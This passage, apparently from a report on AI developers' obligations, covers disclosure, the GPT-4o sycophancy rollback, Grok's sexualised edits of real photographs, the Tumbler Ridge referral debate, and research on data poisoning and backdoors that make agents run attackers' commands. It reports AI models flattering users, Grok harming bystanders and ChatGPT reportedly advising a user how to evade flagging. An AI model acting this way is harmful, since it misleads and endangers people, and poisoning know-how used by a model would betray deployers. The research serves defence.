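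Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A rival that knew how a developer had cleaned its data or divided its computing power could copy the approach without paying for the experiments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addresses this concern by suggesting that developers publish rounded or summarised figures, or give information to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay. The paper is about models that developers use in their own research, but its suggestions apply to released models too. IBM has gone further and disclosed that one of its small models cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. However, a company that spends a hundred times as much may have more to lose.

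Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations or personal details from training data, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing about them. Anthropic has released findings from a million conversations with Claude, grouped by subject, which show researchers what people use the system for without exposing anyone's messages.

Fear of lawsuits is probably the most powerful reason for secrecy in practice. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025, and a developer that lists its sources may give future claimants evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that liability also discourages companies from reporting risks. This fear does little to justify secrecy, which disadvantages the people the company may have wronged. But a company that publishes its faults may face more claims than one that never looked for any, and companies will disclose fewer faults if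 courts and customers punish only the disclosed ones.

Private disclosure to regulators deals with several of these concerns. A regulator can see the jailbreak, the unrounded figures and the worst test results without passing them to criminals or competitors. Charnock and colleagues admit that private disclosure can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, because the regulator may dislike what it sees. They argue, however, that the company is better off learning of a problem before it causes an incident.

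But a report filed with a regulator doesn't help the pharmacy unless someone passes on the relevant part. The public also has to trust that the regulator has the staff to read the report and the independence to object. The developer should therefore publish a list of what it has withheld, why, and which outside bodies have seen the withheld material. Anthropic's plan to have reviewers judge the redactions in its risk report on Mythos Preview was a step in this direction.

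### Does disclosure make systems safer?

Some of the best evidence comes from giving outsiders private access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. In another case, a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. In both cases the outsiders could examine the system itself and report to people who could repair it.

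Publicity can also push companies to improve their systems. Raman and colleagues cite audits of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. An audit published in 2018 found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The comparison suggests that publicity helped, although the companies may have differed in other ways. It is also evidence for outside testing rather than for documents that companies write about themselves.

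Raman and colleagues say that audits have changed products only occasionally, and that disclosure guarantees nothing if nobody has the power to demand a remedy. Disclosure can also do harm if it exposes sensitive information. The case for system cards rests mostly on their likely effects. A company that expects outsiders to read its results may test more carefully, and critics can hold it to its published claims. These effects are plausible but would be hard to measure, because the companies that disclose most may already be the most careful.

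The pharmacy needs its own version of the instructions that Anthropic added to its app for conversations about suicide, but it won't write them if the right person there doesn't read the card. The developer knows who its API customers are, so it should send them such findings directly.

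## What does a developer owe once the system is in use?

Suppose a woman complains to a pharmacy that its chatbot said ibuprofen was safe to take with her father's blood thinner. The pharmacy passes the complaint on, and the developer finds 40 similar complaints from other deployers. The developer now knows of the fault and, unlike the pharmacy, can change the model, so it shares the blame for every further wrong answer it could have prevented.

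### From first sign to remedy

Complaints alone are an unreliable way to detect problems, because people seldom complain about an answer they believed. The developer of a hosted model can also sample conversations within its privacy terms, run classifiers over the rest, and look for sudden changes after an update. The UN Guiding Principles give priority to severe and irreversible harm, so the developer should deal with one report of internal bleeding before a thousand about clumsy translations.

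A developer can usually contain a fault long before repairing it. Retraining may take weeks, but it takes only hours to add a filter that sends every question about blood thinners to a pharmacist. If the filter fails, the developer can go back to the previous version or switch the function off. It should tell deployers straight away, because they can reach people it can't. The pharmacy may be able to phone the daughter, whose identity the developer probably doesn't know. If someone has been seriously injured, the developer should also inform the responsible authority, and the law sometimes requires this by a deadline. Once the danger is over, the developer should publish what went wrong, how many people were affected and what has changed.

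### The flattering update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good test of these steps because OpenAI described its mistakes in detail. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

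The update included changes to memory, more recent data, and a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

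Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the update did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI gave more weight to those results than to its testers' unease, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The A/B test deserved less weight because OpenAI had partly trained the model to please users, so the fact that it pleased them was weak evidence that it was good for them.

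By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a few days' exposure mattered.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. The software engineer Willison (2025) had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service failure. Even the second gave no estimate of how many people had acted on bad advice and described no attempt to reach them. Someone who stopped taking heart medication on ChatGPT's advice would probably not have read a company blog. OpenAI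 could have shown a notice inside ChatGPT to everyone who had used the faulty version.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose behaviour contradicted its own published specification. Other developers have the same problem. Business Standard reported that a March 2026 study in *Science* found that 11 models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides or medical advice, saying that ChatGPT's reassurance played a part.

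### Withdrawing a model people are attached to

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. It did not cite safety as a reason in the announcement.

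If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, even a tenth of a percent of them would be 100,000 people. *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (ARY News, 2026) reported that some users grieved for GPT-4o on Reddit, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others built their own versions. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, so removing it from ChatGPT did not end its use.

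These users had a fair complaint that they got only 15 days' notice before losing the model. That may be enough for someone who uses a model to draft stories, but not for a widower who has talked to it every night for a year. The developer encouraged his attachment by giving the model a warm manner and a memory, so the developer should help him leave gradually. It could give several months' warning, let him save his conversations, and have the model encourage him to see other people. The developer doesn't owe him the model forever, particularly if the agreeable manner he misses also makes the model unsafe for him.

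### Grok and the undressed photographs

Bystanders suffered most in the next case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok edited the photographs to show women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or underwear, and posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The number of unlawful images was probably much lower, though still far too high, because the group's definition included adults in swimwear and it could not tell which of them had consented.

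X first threatened to punish users who asked for illegal material. On 9 January it limited image-making by Grok on X to paying subscribers, although people could still use the separate Grok app for free. On 14 January it said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit real people into revealing clothes, and that it would block some other requests in countries where such images were illegal. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests.

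Governments acted while X was still changing its rules. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January.

X could have switched off the editing of real people's photographs on the first day and worked out more detailed rules afterwards. That would have annoyed some people who wanted harmless edits, but it would have spared others a humiliation they could not undo. Charging for the function did not help the women in the pictures, who needed X to take the images down, find copies and give them someone to contact. xAI could not claim surprise, because Kapoor and colleagues had described this use of image models almost two years earlier.

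### Reports from outsiders

In 2023 a group of researchers found that an odd request made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They had to follow the common practice for software security flaws because there was no settled procedure for AI.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would fill in a standard report form. Developers would protect the people who sent reports and accept reports about every kind of flaw, whereas many reward programmes had covered only security holes. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. For example, a useful report about a pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer on ibuprofen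 would give the model's version, the question, the pharmacy's instructions to the chatbot if known, and how often the error occurred in a set number of attempts, such as ten.

Testers need protection because finding a flaw often means breaking the terms of use. A researcher who checks whether a model will give dangerous advice has to ask for it, which may look like misuse to an automated system. The company can close her account, and she may fear a lawsuit. A safe harbour, as Longpre and colleagues call it, is a developer's promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith, follow published rules, avoid other people's data and allow time for the flaw to be fixed. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the protection should depend on what someone did rather than on a university affiliation. The promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company.

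Developers may reasonably fear getting many poor reports, but a standard form makes those quicker to sort. If a developer doesn't respond, testers can still make a problem public. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, has an entry on OpenAI and a Canadian school shooting, a case where the danger came from a user. The entry includes TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026).

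### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 people were injured, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

In June 2025, the future Tumbler Ridge shooter described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her account, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. British Columbia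 has since sued, alleging that the reviewers had recommended a referral and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported. No court has ruled on these allegations.

After the police named the killer, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on that account how to avoid being flagged again, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The ban on her first account had not kept her off ChatGPT or alerted anyone who might have helped.

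O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Some had begun months before the shooting. Mental health and behavioural experts now advised on difficult cases, and OpenAI would consider a referral even if a user had not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

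OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits on what ChatGPT tells people about past massacres and weapons. It also said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but did not break the figure down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

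OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's lawsuit claims that a call could have prevented the shooting, but this is uncertain. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily taken guns away, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026). A report from OpenAI might have added little to what they knew, or it might have been the one fact that made the rest alarming. OpenAI could not know which, because it had never seen the police file. That is a good reason to let the police judge borderline cases, although the number of such cases makes this difficult.

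### The arithmetic of rare events

The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. Whether or not anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, it is mathematically sound to worry that a rule requiring a report in one such case would require thousands of reports.

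If a service has 700 million users and one in a million reveals a real plan for serious violence in a given year, that is 700 people. An automated system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the other users would flag 630 dangerous people and about 700,000 harmless ones, including novelists, history students and people who are just angry. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

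Human reviewers greatly improve these figures. If they clear 99% of the harmless people and recognise 90% of the dangerous ones, the police will receive 567 correct reports and 7,000 false alarms, or about one correct report in 13. If the company lowers its standard so that reviewers refer 5% of the harmless people instead of 1%, false alarms rise to 35,000. The police can then learn of at most 63 more dangerous people, because the automated system missed the rest. Each extra correct report therefore comes with at least 444 extra false ones.

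| | Dangerous people reported | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 630 | 700,000 |
| Strict review | 567 | 7,000 |
| Looser review | At most 630 | 35,000 |

A visit from armed officers can go badly, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and the police would have less time for each report. Some people would still accept 444 needless visits for a chance to stop one massacre, and the trade looks even better in hindsight, after an attack. The figure of 444 also depends heavily on the invented rates. If real plans were ten times rarer, each extra correct report would come with over 4,000 false ones.

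At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make a little over 800 referrals a year. That suggests a strict standard for referral, but readers can't tell from the total how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous people OpenAI missed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. The regular reports OpenAI plans to publish from early 2027 should include the number of accounts its staff reviewed, the number they referred and, where police disclose them, the outcomes of those referrals.

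### Privacy and trust

Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against lowering the threshold for reporting users to police. He warns that a lower threshold would encourage companies to watch users more closely and expose innocent people to investigation. The same rule could then spread to email and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. He would rather make companies publish their standards and the number of people they report, and have the government set uniform rules if those standards prove too strict.

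Distrust could also make reporting less effective. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before he tells a person, and a good reply might persuade him to get help. If he expects to be reported to the police, he may say nothing, or switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody else will see what he writes.

These are strong reasons against reporting every dark remark, but not against reporting a specific threat. Therapists have faced the same conflict. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists who recognise, or should recognise, such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A developer knows its users less well than a therapist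 knows a patient, and its staff can't ask them follow-up questions in person. It therefore needs more evidence before it acts, but once it has that evidence, the victim's claim to protection is just as strong.

A 2026 Florida case resembles Tarasoff's. A 25-year-old man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. She told the local police that he had also been harassing her by phone and online, and they arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). His lawyer said he had owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*), so nobody knows whether he would have carried out the threat. The referral was still right, because he had named a victim and described a plan, and the police could check both with her.

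### A parent, a doctor or the police

The police are the right people to tell when a user puts someone else in danger. If users are a danger mainly to themselves, the police may frighten them more than help them. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI's 2025 policy sent threats against others to reviewers who could call the police, but responded to talk of suicide with offers of support.

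Parents have a stronger claim to know about a 14-year-old's distress than about an adult son's. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, and it may alert them if its system and its reviewers find signs of acute distress. The alert tells parents only what they need to keep the child safe. This is a sensible compromise, but a developer should be able to withhold the alert if the child is afraid of the parent who would receive it.

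OpenAI announced in April that it would let adult users name a trusted contact to receive such notices. The widower could choose his sister while he is well, so a later message to her would respect his wishes. A developer seldom knows who a user's doctor is and shouldn't try to find out. When the widower says he has stopped taking his heart tablets, the chatbot should tell him plainly to ring his doctor and offer to help him plan the call. The pharmacy, which already has his prescriptions, could ask a pharmacist to phone him.

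A developer should call the police when trained reviewers find a credible threat of serious violence, even if the user hasn't mentioned a date or a weapon. It should keep the decision away from people responsible for the company's growth or reputation, record the reasons, and let an outside body check a sample of cases, including those it chose not to report. The cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) points out in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that the public can't tell whether a safety system works if nobody can examine its threshold.

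### How fast to give notice

On 11 February, the day after the shooting, a representative of British Columbia's government met OpenAI employees to discuss the company's interest in opening a Canadian office. According to the premier's office, OpenAI asked for a police contact the next day but told nobody in the government that it might have evidence. The Post Millennial relayed this account from the Globe and Mail. The employees at the meeting may not have known about the banned account. But a company that bans people for violent chats should arrange a police contact in advance and check its records within hours of an attack.

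How quickly a developer should give notice depends on what the recipient can do with it. The police need to hear of an imminent threat within hours, and deployers should hear of a dangerous fault on the day the developer confirms it. The developer should warn users as soon as it can tell them something useful, such as to check last week's medical advice with a doctor. A full public account can wait until the developer understands the cause. OpenAI published its longer explanation of the GPT-4o update a week after the rollout finished, which was quick enough because it had already restored the old version.

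Developers often want to be certain before they tell anyone about a problem, since an early notice may be wrong or may point attackers to an unfixed vulnerability. They can reduce both risks by first privately telling the people who can act, and by stating what they don't yet know. But waiting leaves users exposed to the problem. If 200 people a day ask the model about blood thinners and it gets 5% of the answers wrong, a developer that spends three weeks confirming the cause before it warns the pharmacies will have let 210 more people receive a dangerous answer.

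## How can tampering with data or suppliers change a released model?

Developers train models on text by strangers and examples from contractors, and they run software that volunteers maintain. Anyone who can alter these may be able to alter a model before the public uses it. If a model gives wrong answers about blood thinners, for example, someone outside the company may have caused the fault, though the developer usually looks for its own mistake, such as careless data collection or a badly chosen reward.

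Most research on such tampering concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the input. If the pharmacy let its chatbot arrange repeat prescriptions, a model with a backdoor could handle thousands of them correctly and then send a customer's medical records to a stranger when the trigger appeared. Banerjee, writing for the think tank IAPS, lists two other ways to subvert a model: a systematic ideological bias, and a secret loyalty that makes it serve someone's interests.

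### Where an outsider can get in

| Point of entry | Who could reach it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the developer later collects | What the model learns in pretraining |
| Contracted training data | A dishonest contractor, or someone who breaks into a data vendor | The examples and ratings in post-training |
| Software packages | Whoever controls or hijacks a package that the developer installs | Anything the package can reach on the developer's computers, possibly including data and weights |
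| Downloaded models | Whoever publishes the model, or alters the file on its way to the user | The weights themselves |
| Hardware | A supplier of chips or servers, or another customer on the same rented machine | Stored weights and the calculations that use them |

An attacker can publish a web page to tamper with training data without breaking into any system, but can't know whether the developer will collect the page or whether later training will undo its effect. Rewriting the finished weights avoids that uncertainty, but the attacker first has to get into the developer's systems or persuade people to download the altered version.

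### Poisoned web pages

In February 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, that an outsider could realistically get harmful material into the huge datasets that developers collect from the web. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, which may change owner after the list is published. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have given them control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets. Wikipedia's volunteers soon reverse most vandalism, but a copy of the site made before they do so preserves it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, as recounted in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

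Carlini and colleagues did not poison any dataset, so they showed that attackers could tamper with one, but not what a model would learn from it. Their study also made tampering foreseeable, so since 2023 a developer that trains on unchecked web data can hardly claim to be surprised by it.

### How many documents does it take?

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If so, the largest models would be protected, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

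Souly and colleagues, some of them at AISI and Anthropic, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

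The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison enough to prevent the attack. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens, and the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. If poisoning had required the same percentage in the largest model, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents.

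Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, they used a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. The study therefore shows that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would still work once the model was released.

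### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Safety training may not remove a backdoor that an attacker has planted in a model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained backdoors into models for *Sleeper Agents* and then tried to remove them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a range of safety training methods failed. The backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But the researchers had complete control over the training that planted the backdoors, which an outsider who posts web pages does not have.

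Later that year, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four behaviours they planted survived post-training, all except a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence up to that point inconclusive, partly because Zhang's larger models were trained on less data than is usual for their size.

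Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor could survive everything a developer does after pretraining. They studied agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by running commands on a computer. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, training it first on example answers, then on preferences for safe replies, and finally with rewards for completing command-line tasks.

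The table shows how often the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in an ordinary request | Trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
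| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Clean post-training hardly affected the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, it worked for 92.0% of prompts after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Without the trigger, the agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so a pharmacy choosing a model by its benchmark scores could not tell from them whether it has a backdoor.

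The headline figure of 92.7% counts the best of 32 tries, which makes an attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If an agent obeyed the attacker on 8% of individual tries, and the tries were independent, it would still obey at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a released agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure fairly describes the risk across all users but overstates the risk to one user on one occasion. The results also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. A less effective kind of document reached only 3.2% in the largest model, even with the more dangerous trigger.

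### Counts, rates and the largest models

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training documents, the number needed rises in proportion to the size of the training set, but if a fixed number is enough, the share needed falls as the set grows.

Souly and colleagues could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data because they gave larger models more data while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% always meant about 100 million poisoned tokens. Their main experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison in the same amount of data, but it can't show whether 100 million poisoned tokens would still be enough in a much larger training set.

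They also tried lower poisoning rates on the largest model, using the trigger that the attacker must plant. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked for 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues got a far more reliable result with a tenth as many documents, which suggests that a harmful action that must survive post-training is harder to plant than gibberish. But the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a poisoning rate 20 times higher worked for only 0.8% of prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

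The success of a poisoning attack may depend on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned tokens, and the difference matters most for the largest models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If the share determines success, an attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of such a training set would have to publish 15 billion tokens, at least twice the text of English Wikipedia, and somebody would probably notice. If the number determines success, 100 million tokens might be enough. That is about a fiftieth of Wikipedia and might be feasible for a well-funded group.

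Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading ones. Hu and colleagues expect those to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, results from three sizes are limited evidence about models many times larger. Large developers also often train on especially good data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows whether a backdoor would survive that stage. Both studies planted simple, fixed behaviours. An attacker who wanted a coding agent to insert a different subtle flaw into each program might need much more poisoned data, or might fail.

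For now, developers can't rely on the size of their training sets to protect their models from data tampering. But there is no evidence that 250 malicious web pages could put a working backdoor into a current Claude or GPT model.

### The Pravda network

Someone may already be trying to influence models through the web. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visited the sites, so the project suspected that the articles were partly meant for the programs that collect training data.

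A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim in three ways, as an innocent question, a leading question and a request to help spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

These results show that the network's claims reached users, but not that they changed any model's weights. A chatbot with web search can find an article after the user asks a question and repeat its claims. If that happened here, the developer could solve the problem by blocking the sites, without retraining the model. To establish poisoning, researchers would have to get the false claims from a model with search switched off, and ideally compare it with a model trained without the network's articles. NewsGuard's figure is also a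 poor guide to ordinary use, because NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote and some of its questions invited the chatbots to repeat them.

A study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, published later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found a much smaller effect. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable or disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that a shortage of better sources explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

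Some of the articles have plausibly ended up in training data. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Victoria Graf and colleagues, which found that planted content can get into realistic collections of web text. But the network has not necessarily succeeded just because 3.6 million articles is far more than 250 documents. A backdoor can use a trigger that appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicts it, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine is contradicted by thousands of accurate reports. Public evidence supports the claim that search results have been contaminated, but it has not been proven that the models themselves were poisoned.

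### Poisoned examples from contractors

An attacker who reaches the post-training data has fewer later stages of training to worry about. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, but included examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

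Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted a backdoor with as few as 90 training examples, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). A contractor could hide that many in an ordinary delivery of data. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a model on its own leaflets therefore can't assume that doing so removes any existing backdoor.

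In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers warned that the same stage of training could be used against coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, could make these agents run an attacker's code. Three of these researchers also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on a more technical study, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). They planted backdoors in two open-weight models and tested them in three programs that let a model write and run code. The attack worked up to 96.2% of the time. The altered models could outperform the originals on standard tests, which would give people a reason to choose them.

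That success rate is for an unusually powerful attacker, who controls all of the fine-tuning and then publishes the finished model. It applies to a malicious publisher on a model hub, and much less to a contractor who slips bad examples into another company's data. Syros and colleagues also found coding agents harder to tamper with than chat models, because the researchers' first attempts damaged the model's general coding ability. They expect this to get easier as tools improve.

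### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects applications to AI services and is typically downloaded millions of times a day. The code was designed to collect passwords and other credentials, and was removed within hours of its discovery.

Mercor, one of the thousands of companies affected, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed the breach. A second hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach may also have exposed customers' datasets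 and details of their secret projects.

This account describes only theft and suspected theft. Nolan reported no evidence that anyone had changed a training example or a model, though outside investigators were still working when the article appeared on 2 April. It would therefore be wrong to cite Mercor as a case of data poisoning.

Stealing a vendor's files and altering them harm different people. Theft may expose experts' personal details and a developer's trade secrets, but it doesn't change the model's answers. If someone alters the files, the developer may have to find the bad examples and retrain the model to protect its users. One break-in can lead to both, because credentials that let a thief read a database may also let him write to it. Mercor's customers therefore had good reason to check the data they had received, even without evidence that anyone had changed it.

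A similar attack hit Microsoft on 17 November. Attackers published two malicious versions of its Agent Framework, a package that programmers use to build agents and download almost 200,000 times a month. According to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, the package kept working normally while hidden code stole credentials for cloud services, GitHub and OpenAI. The package repository removed both versions in under an hour. ETN did not report any altered models either, but the attackers had also targeted the automated systems that companies use to build and publish software. Access to those systems could let them spread malicious code to other projects.

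### Altered weights and hardware

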